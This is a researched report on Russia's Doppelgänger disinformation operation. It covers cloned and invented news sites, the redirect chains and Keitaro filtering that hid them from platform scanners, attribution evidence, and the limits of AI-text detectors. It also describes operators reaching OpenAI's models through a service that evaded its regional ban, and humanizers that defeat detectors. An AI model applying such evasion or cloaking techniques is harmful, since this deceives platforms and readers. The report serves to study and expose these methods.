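# Recorded Future's 2023 report on AI-written articles and concealment in Russia's Doppelgänger operation

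## The operation and the December 2023 report

Doppelgänger is a Russian influence operation that publishes false news articles on copies of real newspapers' websites and spreads the links through fake social media accounts. It has been active since at least May 2022. Its operators aim to weaken Western support for Ukraine by portraying the Ukrainian government as corrupt or Nazi and by telling readers in Germany, France and elsewhere that sanctions on Russia are ruining their lives. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and several governments attribute the operation to two Russian companies, Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura National Technologies.

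The operation has continued despite repeated exposure. *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (DomainTools, 2026) traced continuous activity from 2022 through 2026. Meta (2026) reported that the people behind Doppelgänger had moved from a single high-volume operation to a series of smaller campaigns.

On 5 December 2023 Insikt Group, the threat research division of the security company Recorded Future, published *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger" Signals Evolving Tactics*. The report examines three of the operation's campaigns, aimed at Ukraine, the United States and Germany. It also covers the chain of redirects that hid the fake sites from platforms, and one site whose articles a language model had probably written. By then other researchers had been following the operation for more than a year.

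### How a cloned site works

A cloned site copies a real outlet's design and uses an address close to the real one. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Doppelganger*, the first full study of the operation, pointed out that 1,589 endings like .com or .de were on the market, so anyone could register a newspaper's name with an ending the newspaper had not bought. The operators took the name of the German tabloid Bild with .llc, .vip and .pics. In other cases they changed or added a letter. Most readers know a newspaper by its name and look and pay little attention to the address bar. To guard against curious visitors, the operators made each false article open only at its exact address and sent most other traffic to the genuine newspaper.

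Meta's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022) describes one clone in detail. In early July 2022 the operators registered a web address that imitated the Guardian's but ended in .co.com. They posted an article there accusing Ukraine of staging the murder of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, during the Russian occupation. The page carried a real Guardian journalist's photograph and the time stamp of an article the journalist had published that day. Links to the Guardian's front page and live news ticker worked, but some other links were dead and the "Support the Guardian" banner was missing. The same day, the operators published the article in Italian on a clone of the news agency ANSA and in German on a clone of Der Spiegel. They also published it in six languages on Reliable Recent News (RRN), their own news brand.

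The operators put much less care into promotion. Fake accounts posted the links as comments under real Facebook Pages, and each account typically posted the same link up to a dozen times with a different comment each time. An unusually large number of these invented people claimed to work at Netflix. Some of the comments appeared under posts about sport and fashion, where nobody was discussing the war. Meta's investigators described the effort as an attempted "smash-and-grab", in which the operators pushed the fake sites as widely as possible and hoped that some real people would see them before the platforms did.

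Some articles were less blatant than the one about Bucha. One, on a Spiegel clone, was about German breweries struggling with energy and grain prices. Its accompanying video called for an end to the sanctions on Russia only in a caption at the end.

The operation also used one fake to support another. Alaphilippe and colleagues describe how, in July 2022, a clone of the news agency RBC-Ukraine carried a poll on whether readers would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Within days, a fake Bild video cited a poll in which 68% of Ukrainian respondents supposedly chose Russia. The Swedish foundation Qurium, which did the technical work for the study, examined later polls on a Bild clone and found that the results had been written into the page's code before anyone voted.

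### What was known before December 2023

The German outlets T-Online and Süddeutsche Zeitung published the first leads in August 2022. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, followed them up. On 27 September it published a study by Alaphilippe and colleagues that named the operation Doppelgänger. The researchers found clones of 17 media outlets and listed 56 domains, which the operators had bought between May and September. They could still trace about 80 pieces of disinformation, most of them in German, on these domains.

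Alaphilippe and colleagues did not name a culprit. Some of the domains came from a Russian registrar, the video files came from computers set up in Russian, and one of those computers was set to the time zone of Irkutsk in Siberia. This evidence pointed to Russia, but they said they could not rule out a false flag. They also thought the operation had failed, since most of its engagement came from fake likes the operators had bought.

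Meta, which could see accounts and advertising payments that outsiders could not, published its own findings the same month. It removed 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages, one Group and 29 Instagram accounts. About 4,000 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, and the operators had spent about $105,000 on advertising. Meta counted more than 60 fake websites. It found that the operators spread their clones fairly evenly over six countries until mid-July 2022, then created at least 40 more domains, all imitating German outlets. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, called the network the largest of its kind that Meta had disrupted since the war in Ukraine began.

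Meta attributed the operation to SDA and Structura in December 2022, according to the timeline in EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022). Insikt Group later noted that SDA's clients include Russian government agencies, local authorities and state-owned enterprises as well as private companies. The client list does not by itself prove which client, if any, ordered the operation.

By August 2023 the operators had added the United States and Israel to their targets and were imitating the Washington Post, Fox News and NATO. *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) called Doppelgänger "the largest and the most aggressively persistent Russian-origin operation" that Meta had taken down since 2017. Insikt Group repeated this judgement in December but described the network as "sponsored by Russia". Meta had claimed only that the operation came from Russia and that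 two companies ran it.

The French government published its own findings on 13 June 2023, after VIGINUM, the service it created in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference, had tracked the campaign for about a year. VIGINUM calls the campaign RRN, after the news brand. European Pravda's *How Russia Falsifies Western News and Tries to Undermine Support for Ukraine* (2023) reports that VIGINUM had found 355 domain names. Babel's *A large-scale disinformation campaign about Russia's war in Ukraine was exposed* gives the period as June 2022 to May 2023 and adds that VIGINUM found 58 fake articles under the names of the French outlets Le Monde, Le Figaro, Le Parisien and 20 Minutes. From late May 2023 the operators also imitated the French foreign ministry's website, where they announced an invented tax to fund support for Ukraine.

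According to the European Federation of Journalists (2023), VIGINUM found that Russian or Russian-speaking individuals and several Russian companies were involved, which fits Meta's attribution. The French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, went further and spoke of state involvement, and DW, in *France uncovers major Russian disinformation campaign* (2023), reported that Russian embassies and cultural institutes had taken part. In 2022 Meta had already seen the Facebook Pages of Russian diplomatic missions in Malaysia, Sweden, Hungary, Slovakia and Bangladesh share links to RRN. Parts of the Russian state therefore helped spread the material, though sharing a link is weaker evidence of state responsibility than a contract or an order would be.

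EU sanctions followed within weeks. On 28 July 2023, the Council of the EU announced sanctions against seven individuals and five entities, including SDA, Structura and some of the people who run them. The measures freeze the assets of everyone listed and forbid EU citizens and companies to make funds available to them. The listed individuals also may not enter or travel through the EU. Insikt Group dates the sanctions slightly too late, to August 2023; Cimpanu (2023), in *EU sanctions Russian disinformation network*, reported them on 31 July.

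In November 2023, France accused Doppelgänger of exploiting the Stars of David spray-painted on buildings in Paris. VIGINUM had detected more than a thousand automated X accounts, linked to RRN, spreading pictures of the graffiti. The accusation therefore concerned the spreading of the pictures. EU DisinfoLab notes that Meta later exposed a separate network, which claimed that Russian intelligence had hired it to take part in the graffiti itself.

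The other statement came from the US State Department. Insikt Group cites it as attributing Doppelgänger to SDA and Structura, but it was about a disinformation effort aimed at Latin America. It is good evidence that the two companies did this kind of work elsewhere, and much weaker evidence of who built the clones of European newspapers.

### The three campaigns

Insikt Group found the Ukrainian campaign in early November 2023. More than 800 social media accounts, all registered the month before, were posting links to clones of three Ukrainian news organisations (UNIAN, Obozrevatel and RBC-Ukraine). The articles were meant to persuade Ukrainians that they were losing and that their allies were about to abandon them. The operators wrote on the Obozrevatel clone that the United States was putting Israel ahead of Ukraine. Their fake UNIAN articles focused on heavy casualties and a failing military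 strategy, and one was headlined "The money ran out". On the RBC-Ukraine clone, they claimed that Washington planned to replace President Volodymyr Zelensky with Oleksiy Arestovych, a former presidential adviser.

Most of these methods had been used before. EU DisinfoLab's September 2022 domain list already included clones of RBC-Ukraine and Obozrevatel, though none of UNIAN. Insikt Group added new accounts and addresses, and proof that the operators were still active after the sanctions.

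In the American and German campaigns, by contrast, Insikt Group found six invented outlets, meaning fake news sites that do not imitate any existing publication.

| Outlet | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Election Watch | United States | President Biden is losing support, in the tone of neutral election coverage |
| MyPride | United States | LGBTQ+ activism divides society and distracts government |
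| Warfare Insider | United States | The US military is overstretched, and aid to Ukraine makes it weaker |
| Besuchszweck ("purpose of visit") | Germany | Migration is overwhelming Germany and Europe |
| Grenzezank ("border dispute") | Germany | Ukraine is splitting Germany and NATO, and German leaders are incompetent |
| Haüyne Scherben ("haüyne shards", after a blue mineral) | Germany | Bad policy and support for Ukraine are wrecking the German economy |

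The site MyPride has the name of a gay rights magazine, but its operators used it to attack inclusion policies in the armed forces and LGBTQ+ education in public schools. In July 2023, Warfare Insider published an article saying that the US was running out of ammunition because it was supplying Ukraine. The German sites were blunter. In October 2023, Besuchszweck published an article predicting that civil war was likely in Europe as the number of Muslims grew, and the operators of Grenzezank wrote that Ukraine was ready to surrender but that America and Germany would not allow it. Insikt Group found no significant bias in Election Watch, however, and suspected that AI authorship might be the reason.

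The operators promoted the American sites far less than the Ukrainian clones or the German material. Insikt Group counted just over 30 attempts to spread one Election Watch article on 11 November and at least 74 posts on 19 October that used an address connected with Warfare Insider.

Invented outlets matter because they are harder to find than clones of real sites. A newspaper can find clones by searching new domain registrations for its own name, a platform can block addresses that resemble well-known ones, and anyone who doubts an article can compare it with the real site. The victim of a clone also has a legal claim, which is how France recovered the domain of the fake foreign ministry site in October 2023. An invented outlet has no original to compare it with and no publisher with a reason to complain. An investigator has to show that an unfamiliar, opinionated site belongs to a foreign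 operation, when plenty of honest sites look much the same. For this reason, Insikt Group thought the operators wanted a longer-lasting network. The drawback for the operators is that an unknown site can't exploit the trust that readers have in Der Spiegel.

The invented outlets were only partly a new tactic, although Insikt Group presented them as one. RRN, itself an invented outlet, dates from the spring of 2022, and Meta had also described several smaller brands from that period, with names such as "The truth is not a weapon". The operators registered the domains of Besuchszweck and MyPride in February 2023, and Meta had already linked Besuchszweck to the operation that August. The newer element was a set of sites that were each tailored to one country and usually to one theme. The operators used these sites alongside the clones in the same weeks. A year later CeMAS (2024), a German research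 organisation, still described a campaign that spread articles from both counterfeit and original news sites.

Insikt Group wrote that the Ukrainian campaign was "almost certainly" the work of Doppelgänger, but that the American and German campaigns were only "likely" so, a much weaker term in intelligence analysis. The evidence linking the six outlets to the operation is shared technical infrastructure and accounts that promoted some of the German sites alongside known clones of Der Spiegel and Welt. The link is strongest for Besuchszweck because Meta had made the same connection separately. In the short summary on its website, Recorded Future states without qualification that Doppelgänger created all six.

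Election Watch is one of the "likely" sites, so the claim that Doppelgänger used AI to write articles depends on two separate judgements being correct: that the operation ran Election Watch and that AI wrote its articles.

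## How the operation hid its websites, and how they were traced

On 11 November 2023, social media accounts posted links to an Election Watch article about delays in humanitarian aid to the Middle East. The links led to an unrelated website, which forwarded visitors to a second one, which forwarded them to the article, so the links did not show Election Watch's address. Recorded Future's Insikt Group found the same kind of chain behind the Ukrainian clones and the other five invented outlets.

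### From the post to the article

The chain began when an automated account replied to a stranger's post with a link. Most of the accounts had no followers, or almost none, so hardly anyone would have seen the link on their own pages. Replying put it where people were already reading.

The link went to what Insikt Group calls a first-stage website. Insikt Group listed 32 of these, many with names that could belong to small businesses, such as a concrete firm, a battery shop or a garage. A platform's blocklist can stop posts that contain the address of a known Spiegel clone, but the operators posted the first-stage address instead. If the platform blocked that address, they lost a cheap domain name and could switch to another.

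SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, tracked the network from late November 2023. In its report, which Red Sky Alliance republished, it found that the first-stage domains were typically active for only a few days at a time. Many had names that seemed computer-generated, with the same words followed by a changing number.

The first-stage website also controlled the link preview. When somebody posts a link, the platform takes a title and picture from the page's code and shows them under the post. The operators wrote both into the first-stage page, often using a picture from a public publishing tool. Readers saw what looked like an ordinary news item, and a moderator who checked the picture's source would not have found the fake news site.

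The browser then went to a second-stage website. This page contained text unrelated to the campaign and a script disguised in Base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. When the browser ran the script, it sent a short label, the campaign ID, to a tracking server. The server returned another script, which took the visitor to the article. Because the operators stored the article's address on the server, a scanner that downloaded the second-stage page without running its script would find only the unrelated text.

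The tracking server ran Keitaro, commercial software that advertising agencies use to direct visitors and count clicks. Insikt Group recognised the software by its login page, which had the same form as those on other Keitaro servers. Qurium had already reported that the operation used Keitaro.

Insikt Group could not see the operators' settings and could only infer that they had built the chain to avoid detection. The Bavarian domestic intelligence service, BayLfV, later saw the settings. Its *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* examines two of the operation's Keitaro servers, one for X and one for Facebook, with data from May 2023 to July 2024. The operators filtered visitors by location, language and browser type, and added their own entries to Keitaro's daily lists of blocked addresses. BayLfV concluded that they were trying to keep out the scanners that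 X and Facebook use to find such campaigns, which confirmed Insikt Group's inference.

Some of the fake news sites opened only for visitors from the target country, though the operators sometimes got this wrong. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes English, German and Polish articles that opened only from a French internet address. Search engines generally did not list the clones, according to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), a sworn statement by an FBI agent.

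### The accounts

The 800 accounts in the Ukrainian campaign were easy to recognise as a group. All of them had joined in October 2023, and nearly all had a username made of a first name, a letter and five or six digits. Most of the names were common Western ones such as Jeff or Donna, which was odd for accounts addressing Ukrainians and may mean that the operators had acquired the accounts in bulk. The accounts replied to posts at regular intervals, such as every few minutes, and Insikt Group thought their comments came from a shared set of prompts. Insikt Group does not name the platform, but the example posts it links to are on X. The platform suspended many of the accounts during the investigation, but dozens stayed active.

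Insikt Group found another 1,200 accounts promoting other Doppelgänger material, which brought its total to over 2,000. The real number was almost certainly higher. Some accounts promoted more than one campaign at a time. On 14 November, at least 30 accounts promoted Besuchszweck and Grenzezank, and many of these also posted links to clones of Der Spiegel and Welt. Over that day and the next, at least 60 accounts promoted a single Grenzezank article that blamed Ukraine for the state of the German economy.

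SentinelLabs later found groups of accounts that had joined X in the same month and reposted the same material at almost the same time, which suggests they were centrally controlled. Some of these accounts regularly posted without any of the operation's links, and others stayed idle for long periods. By 2024 the network was far larger than the one Insikt Group had described. The German Federal Foreign Office counted several million tweets within a few weeks, or several per second.

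### What the concealment gave away

The operators had to send so many links through the chain that they reused its parts. Investigators used these shared parts to connect the websites to each other.

All the second-stage websites that Insikt Group found shared one IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. The address belonged to BL Networks, a UK-based hosting company. Insikt Group looked it up in URLscan, a public service that loads web pages and records which other addresses they contact. The records connected it to the three Ukrainian clones, RRN, all six invented outlets, and clones of Fox News, the Washington Post, Welt, Le Parisien and Le Point. These final websites would have seemed to have little in common to someone who looked only at them.

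The first-stage websites are less useful as evidence. They used seven IP addresses, most of them at Russian "bulletproof" hosts, companies that tolerate customers other hosts would remove. Password thieves had used some of the same companies, so a shared host is weak evidence of who is behind a site.

Insikt Group's account of this hosting also contains two discrepancies. It gives the same network number, AS210644, for two companies, Shelter LLC and Aeza. Such a number identifies one network, so either one entry is wrong or both companies used the same network, and Insikt Group does not explain which. The text mentions seven first-stage websites at the host Sprinthost, while the appendix lists 19. These discrepancies do not affect the attribution of the six outlets, which does not depend on who hosted the first stage.

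Insikt Group decoded the scripts on several second-stage websites and recovered 12 campaign IDs, each made up of a country, a date and a target. For example, the operators used US-08-11_fox-news for a link to their Fox News clone. BayLfV found the same format inside Keitaro and confirmed that the date is the day the operators created the entry. The team that handled X adopted the format at the start of October 2023. The Facebook team instead named each entry with the false story's title in Russian.

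Election Watch's ID was US-11-11_electionwatch, so the operators created an entry for the site in their tracking system on 11 November, the same day as the 30 or more attempts to promote its article. The first date comes from a script on a web page and the second from a count of posts, so the match is good evidence that the same people were behind the website and the posts. (Insikt Group's report gives the article's title as "Futile Attempts" in the text and "Futile Efforts" in a caption.)

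The dates also match for Warfare Insider, whose ID is from 19 October, the day of the 74 posts. But Grenzezank's ID is from 31 October, two weeks before the promotion that Insikt Group described. Both dates can be correct, because the operators kept creating new entries. BayLfV counted 7,983 entries on the two servers, and Insikt Group had recovered only a few.

BayLfV also found evidence of where the operators worked. They logged in mainly from Russian networks and mostly kept office hours. In the week of Russia's Victory Day holiday in May 2024, they created only 30 entries, compared with 337 in the last week of that month. They usually tested a link before releasing it, and Keitaro recorded these test clicks, many of them from the same Russian addresses. Once, someone trying to enter the Linux command "cd" typed the Cyrillic letters "св" because the keyboard was set to Russian.

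The operators kept using the method after these details were published. Intrinsec's *Doppelgänger* describes a January 2025 campaign in which they used Kehr, a commercial redirection service that its owners advertise on Russian-language underground forums. DomainTools still found a layer of redirects and tracking in 2026.

### Whose websites were they?

The Ukrainian clones are fairly easy to attribute, because a copy of a real news site is obviously fake and these copies shared a server address with clones that researchers already knew. The US Department of Justice later reported that one customer account at the domain seller GoDaddy had leased the Obozrevatel and RBC-Ukraine clones along with 28 others, including clones of Le Monde, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post. The customer gave the name Iakov Shultz and a Polish address. The RBC-Ukraine clone was paid for with a card that a US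 bank had issued to an American company with employees in Russia. In September 2024, the FBI asked a court for permission to seize 32 domains, including the RBC-Ukraine clone. The FBI agent took it for an imitation of the Russian media group RBK, but its articles were about Ukraine, which better fits Insikt Group's view that it imitated RBC-Ukraine.

The invented outlets are harder to attribute, because the redirect chain proves only that the operation promoted a site, and the operators also promoted sites that other people ran. According to the summary of the SentinelLabs findings in Global Security Mag's *Doppelgänger* (2024), the accounts spread articles from third-party websites whenever these suited the operation's aims. These sites included the German online magazine Telepolis, the newspaper Junge Freiheit and the French broadcaster BFMTV.

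The operators gave these third-party sites campaign IDs in the same format. For example, SentinelLabs published the ID DE-15-11_deutschlandkurier, for a German site that it does not regard as part of the operation. The date in that ID is four days after the date in the Election Watch ID. BayLfV's list of destinations includes all six invented outlets, but it also includes Reuters, Bloomberg and Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

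A Russian propaganda site does not necessarily belong to Doppelgänger. Insikt Group's list of other sites the operation sent readers to includes one that EU DisinfoLab had attributed to InfoRos, an outlet with links to Russian military intelligence. To show that the operation ran a site, investigators need evidence beyond the fact that it promoted the site, and they have much more of this evidence for some of the six sites than for others.

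| Outlet | Hosting and registration | Campaign ID | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besuchszweck | In the same address range as MyPride and Warfare Insider | DE-04-11 | Meta had already linked it to the operation |
| MyPride | Same two IP addresses as Warfare Insider | US-19-10 | Registered three days after Besuchszweck |
| Warfare Insider | Same two IP addresses as MyPride | US-19-10 | At least 74 posts on the date of the ID |
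| Haüyne Scherben | Registered on the same day as Warfare Insider | None recovered | BayLfV lists it as a site the operation ran |
| Grenzezank | Not in the hosting table | DE-31-10 | OpenAI calls it a Doppelganger website |
| Election Watch | Not in the hosting table | US-11-11 | Shares a German subheading with Besuchszweck |

Besuchszweck, MyPride and Warfare Insider shared a range of 256 IP addresses. This proves little by itself, because a hosting company can have many unrelated customers in a range that size, and cheap hosting plans often put several customers on a single address. But the three sites also appeared behind the same redirect chain, and Meta had tied one of them to the operation before Insikt Group looked at it, so it's unlikely that the other two were there by chance.

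For Haüyne Scherben, Insikt Group had only the registration date and the redirect chain. The date is weak evidence because people register large numbers of domains every day. BayLfV's list is more helpful because it includes Haüyne Scherben, Grenzezank and Besuchszweck among 16 German-language sites that the operation ran. The finding is not fully independent, however, because BayLfV took the category from the German Foreign Office, which had concluded that the operation controlled such sites centrally and supplied their content. BayLfV added evidence from the servers that the operators had spread links to the sites.

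Grenzezank is the only one of the six that OpenAI named in its report. People whose accounts OpenAI had linked to the operation used Grenzezank's articles to write posts for a Facebook Page and Group of the same name. That goes beyond promotion, since outsiders don't usually run a Facebook Page in a publication's name. But OpenAI does not explain how it knew that the website itself belonged to Doppelgänger, and it may have relied on earlier research.

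Even if the operation ran all six, it is uncertain which organisation did the work. The US Department of Justice attributes the clones to SDA and Structura, but the original news brands to a third Russian organisation, ANO Dialog. It says the Russian Presidential Administration directed all three. The same articles appeared on the clones and on ANO Dialog's brands, so the organisations evidently worked together. The division between them was also not strict. The FBI found that an SDA employee's email account and the account of an invented German outlet, Journalisten Freikorps, had probably been open on the same device. Meta's attribution of Doppelgänger to SDA and Structura therefore does not establish who produced Election Watch.

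Of the three American sites, Election Watch has the weakest link to the operation. The redirect chain and the campaign ID show that the operators promoted it, but they also promoted Telepolis, so this doesn't show that they built it. The best sign that they did is a German subheading meaning "Related news", which appeared on both Besuchszweck and Election Watch, according to one of Insikt Group's captions. A site for American voters has no use for a German subheading, so whoever built it had probably copied a German site or used the same template. A ready-made German template could have left the same trace on an unconnected site, but such a site would be less likely to also turn up in the operation's tracking system. Insikt Group's "likely" is a fair description of this evidence.

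## How strong the evidence of AI writing is

Recorded Future's Insikt Group said that one of the six invented outlets, Election Watch, was "likely" using a language model to write its articles. It made no such claim about the other five outlets or the cloned sites.

### The evidence from the articles

Insikt Group ran articles from Election Watch through ZeroGPT, a free website that estimates from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. ZeroGPT marked many of them as partly or almost wholly AI-written. The only score Insikt Group published is 66.06%, for "Futile Efforts", the article about aid to the Middle East that the operators promoted on 11 November. It did not report how many articles it tested or how many ZeroGPT classified as human-written. It also published no scores for the other five outlets, so readers cannot tell whether Election Watch stood out.

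The analysts then read the articles and noticed titles that gave no context, frequent use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began with "In conclusion". They linked to searches of the site for these phrases but gave no counts.

The titles are poor evidence of AI writing. MyPride, which Insikt Group did not suspect of using AI, seems to have used the same kind of title, since some of its web addresses end in "sad-surprise" and "why-not-try". One Election Watch address ends in "another-woke-initiatives", a grammatical mistake that a language model would be unlikely to make. If that address follows the article's title, as the address for "Futile Efforts" does, a person probably wrote the title, though not necessarily the text.

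The neutral tone is ambiguous evidence too. Insikt Group thought it might reflect AI's lack of personality and opinion, but also noted that Election Watch advertised itself as balanced, probably to win readers' trust. A human writer trying to seem balanced would also avoid taking sides. Some of the articles seemed to summarise Western news coverage critical of President Biden. A language model can easily write such summaries, but a summary of a mainstream article will sound fairly neutral whoever writes it.

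Insikt Group acknowledged these weaknesses, calling AI-text detectors "relatively unreliable" and qualifying its discussion of what the finding would mean with "if confirmed". *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*, a CyberScoop news article about the findings, put it more bluntly, reporting that the analysts "could not definitively determine" that AI had produced the content.

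### What a detector measures

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes several ways that detectors work. Some calculate how predictable each word is to a language model. Others combine such calculations, for example by comparing the predictions of two models. Still others are classifiers, which learn whatever patterns separate the human and AI texts in large training collections.

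The best-known measure is perplexity, which is roughly how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity is some evidence of AI writing. But people write predictable prose too, especially in a second language or in a field with standard phrases, as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*. No detector can be certain about a text that either a person or a model could have produced.

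ZeroGPT does not explain its results. *DUPE* (2024), a study of ways to fool detectors, found that ZeroGPT's scores for human essays tended to rise as perplexity fell (a correlation of −0.60). The researchers suspected that the detector relies largely on perplexity.

ZeroGPT's figure of 66.06% may be the probability that AI wrote the article, but a detector's percentage can also be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers who use ZeroGPT describe its number differently. Insikt Group's caption describes it as the share of the text that AI generated, while Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, describes it as the likelihood that the text is AI-generated.

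It is also unclear what score makes ZeroGPT label a text as AI. Pratama found that it gave that label to some human-written abstracts that had scored below 30%. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes a text that was accidentally tested twice and received two different percentages. The tool is therefore not precise enough to justify the decimal places in 66.06%.

The score of 66% is still fairly high. Pratama also asked two language models to make human-written abstracts more readable, and three quarters of the results scored about 41% or less on ZeroGPT, where 66% would have been unusual. However, these were academic abstracts, and the models were newer than any available in November 2023.

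### How often detectors are wrong

ZeroGPT has advertised an accuracy of up to 98%. Independent tests have produced lower figures that vary widely. The 2023 test used texts that nine researchers had written or generated for it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) used 300 human texts, including BBC news articles, and 300 AI texts. Pratama used 72 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed and 144 that ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 had written from the titles.

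| Test of ZeroGPT | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* | 0 of 9 | 15 of 18 |
| Saha and Feizi | 11 of 300 (3.7%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |
| Pratama | 12 of 72 (16.7%) | 79 of 144 (55%) |

Saha and Feizi's result somewhat overstates the tool's accuracy, because they chose the cut-off score (about 25%) that worked best on these same texts. In all three tests, ZeroGPT missed AI texts more often than it labelled human texts as AI-written. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports the same tendency for academic abstracts.

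Detectors may mistake translated or non-native English for AI writing, which matters here because the operators were probably Russian speakers. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays written by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. A later study of graduate admission tests found no such bias in detectors built specifically for those essays.

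Park and colleagues compared academic papers that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2025 with professionally corrected versions of the same papers, instead of comparing different groups of writers. To measure false alarms, they used only the papers from before ChatGPT. Across 13 detectors, the false alarm rate on the original versions of these papers ranged from 0% to 100%. After editing, one detector's rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%.

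ZeroGPT was not among those 13 detectors, and the evidence that it is biased against non-native writers is weak. Pratama found that it flagged seven of 36 abstracts by authors in English-speaking countries and five of 36 by authors elsewhere. In the 2023 test, machine translation made its ratings less certain but did not lead it to label any human-written text as AI-written. It rated all nine English originals as human, but only five of nine texts that people had written in other languages and put through machine translation. It rated three of the other four as probably human and one as unclear.

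Light editing by AI had a larger effect. Saha and Feizi had an older model, Llama 2, make extremely minor changes to human texts, and ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results. So if a detector flags an Election Watch article, a model may have written it, or a person may have written it and used a model to edit the English.

Newer detectors are much better at recognising text that comes entirely from a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither made a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors rarely gave an "AI" verdict on essays from before ChatGPT. But counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false alarms about tenfold.

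Detectors are still least reliable on texts that mix human and AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Both missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. Insikt Group linked to archived copies of several Election Watch articles, so researchers could still test them with these newer tools. The results would be more reliable than ZeroGPT's, but they might not distinguish an AI-written article from a human draft that AI had translated or polished.

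### From a flag to a probability

How much a flag should change anyone's mind depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely AI writing was in the first place. If *p* is the starting probability, *s* the share of AI texts that the detector flags and *f* the share of human texts that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives:

probability of AI after a flag = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that before running the detector, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI wrote an article. Among 1,000 such articles, AI would have written 300 and people 700. At Pratama's error rates, ZeroGPT would flag about 165 of the AI articles and 117 of the human ones, so a flagged article would have a 59% chance of being AI-written. At Saha and Feizi's rates, the chance would be 88%.

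| Starting probability (illustrative) | After a flag, Pratama's rates | After a flag, Saha and Feizi's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 30% | 59% | 88% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% |

The starting probabilities are guesses, and neither study tested political news written by people working for a Russian influence operation. The calculation shows only that one flag is real but limited evidence of AI writing, and that the result depends heavily on which error rates apply.

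Insikt Group had flags on many articles, but the flags are not independent. ZeroGPT could make the same mistake every time if one person wrote all the articles in stiff, formulaic English or put them all through the same translation program. If each flag were an independent test, five of them would raise a 30% probability to over 99%, even at Pratama's rates.

The stylistic signs have the same problem. Phrases like "moreover" and "in conclusion" are predictable, and so are the paragraphs people write around them. If ZeroGPT relies on predictability, it was probably reacting to the same formulaic writing that the analysts noticed. Treating the ZeroGPT score and the phrases as separate evidence would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. Insikt Group also does not report whether the analysts already knew the ZeroGPT results when they read the articles.

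It is therefore reasonable to say that a language model "likely" had some part in producing the text. The evidence that a model wrote the articles from scratch is weaker.

### What OpenAI saw in its own accounts

OpenAI had much better evidence that the operation used AI, because it could see what the operators had asked its models to write. It could then look for the same text on social media and websites instead of guessing from the style. On 30 May 2024 it published *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, a report on five influence operations, including Doppelgänger, that it had disrupted in the previous three months.

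OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts, which worked so differently that they seemed to belong to separate teams:

- One cluster wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and 9GAG, a website for sharing memes.
- Another translated articles from Russian into English and French. Many of these appeared on RRN.
- A French-language cluster generated, proofread and corrected articles for a site called France et EU.
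- A German-language cluster turned Grenzezank's articles into Facebook posts.

The cluster that wrote comments reached OpenAI's models through a service that helped people in Russia get around the company's ban on users there. OpenAI cut off the service's access. Some of the operators also asked for cartoons of European politicians and critics of Russia, but the models refused.

The operators were still careless when they used AI. On 9GAG, they attached an AI-written comment about Ukraine to a video about Gaza and posted it in a channel about motor vehicles. The post received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Each time the operators posted a meme or video on 9GAG, three to five of their other accounts replied with messages like "hahaha", and real users often called them bots. On X, a typical post had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests that the shares were fake.

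OpenAI rated this activity 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. A rating of 2 means the operators posted on several platforms but did not reach a real audience on any of them.

This is strong evidence that people working for Doppelgänger used language models, although outsiders cannot fully check it because OpenAI did not publish the account records. Leaked files and a 2026 investigation by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also describe AI use. But OpenAI's evidence does not confirm the claim about Election Watch. Its case study does not mention the site, and the activity it describes took place months after Insikt Group's investigation. The case study does mention Grenzezank, but only in connection with the Facebook posts, not AI-written articles.

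OpenAI also found a different kind of AI use from the one Insikt Group described. Insikt Group suggested that AI might reduce or even remove the need for human writers. The articles for RRN, however, started as Russian texts that OpenAI thought were original compositions, and the model translated them. Only the French cluster generated articles, and even this is less clear in OpenAI's website summary, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which mentions only translating and editing articles. OpenAI found no cluster that wrote English news articles from scratch, as Insikt Group thought someone had done for Election Watch.

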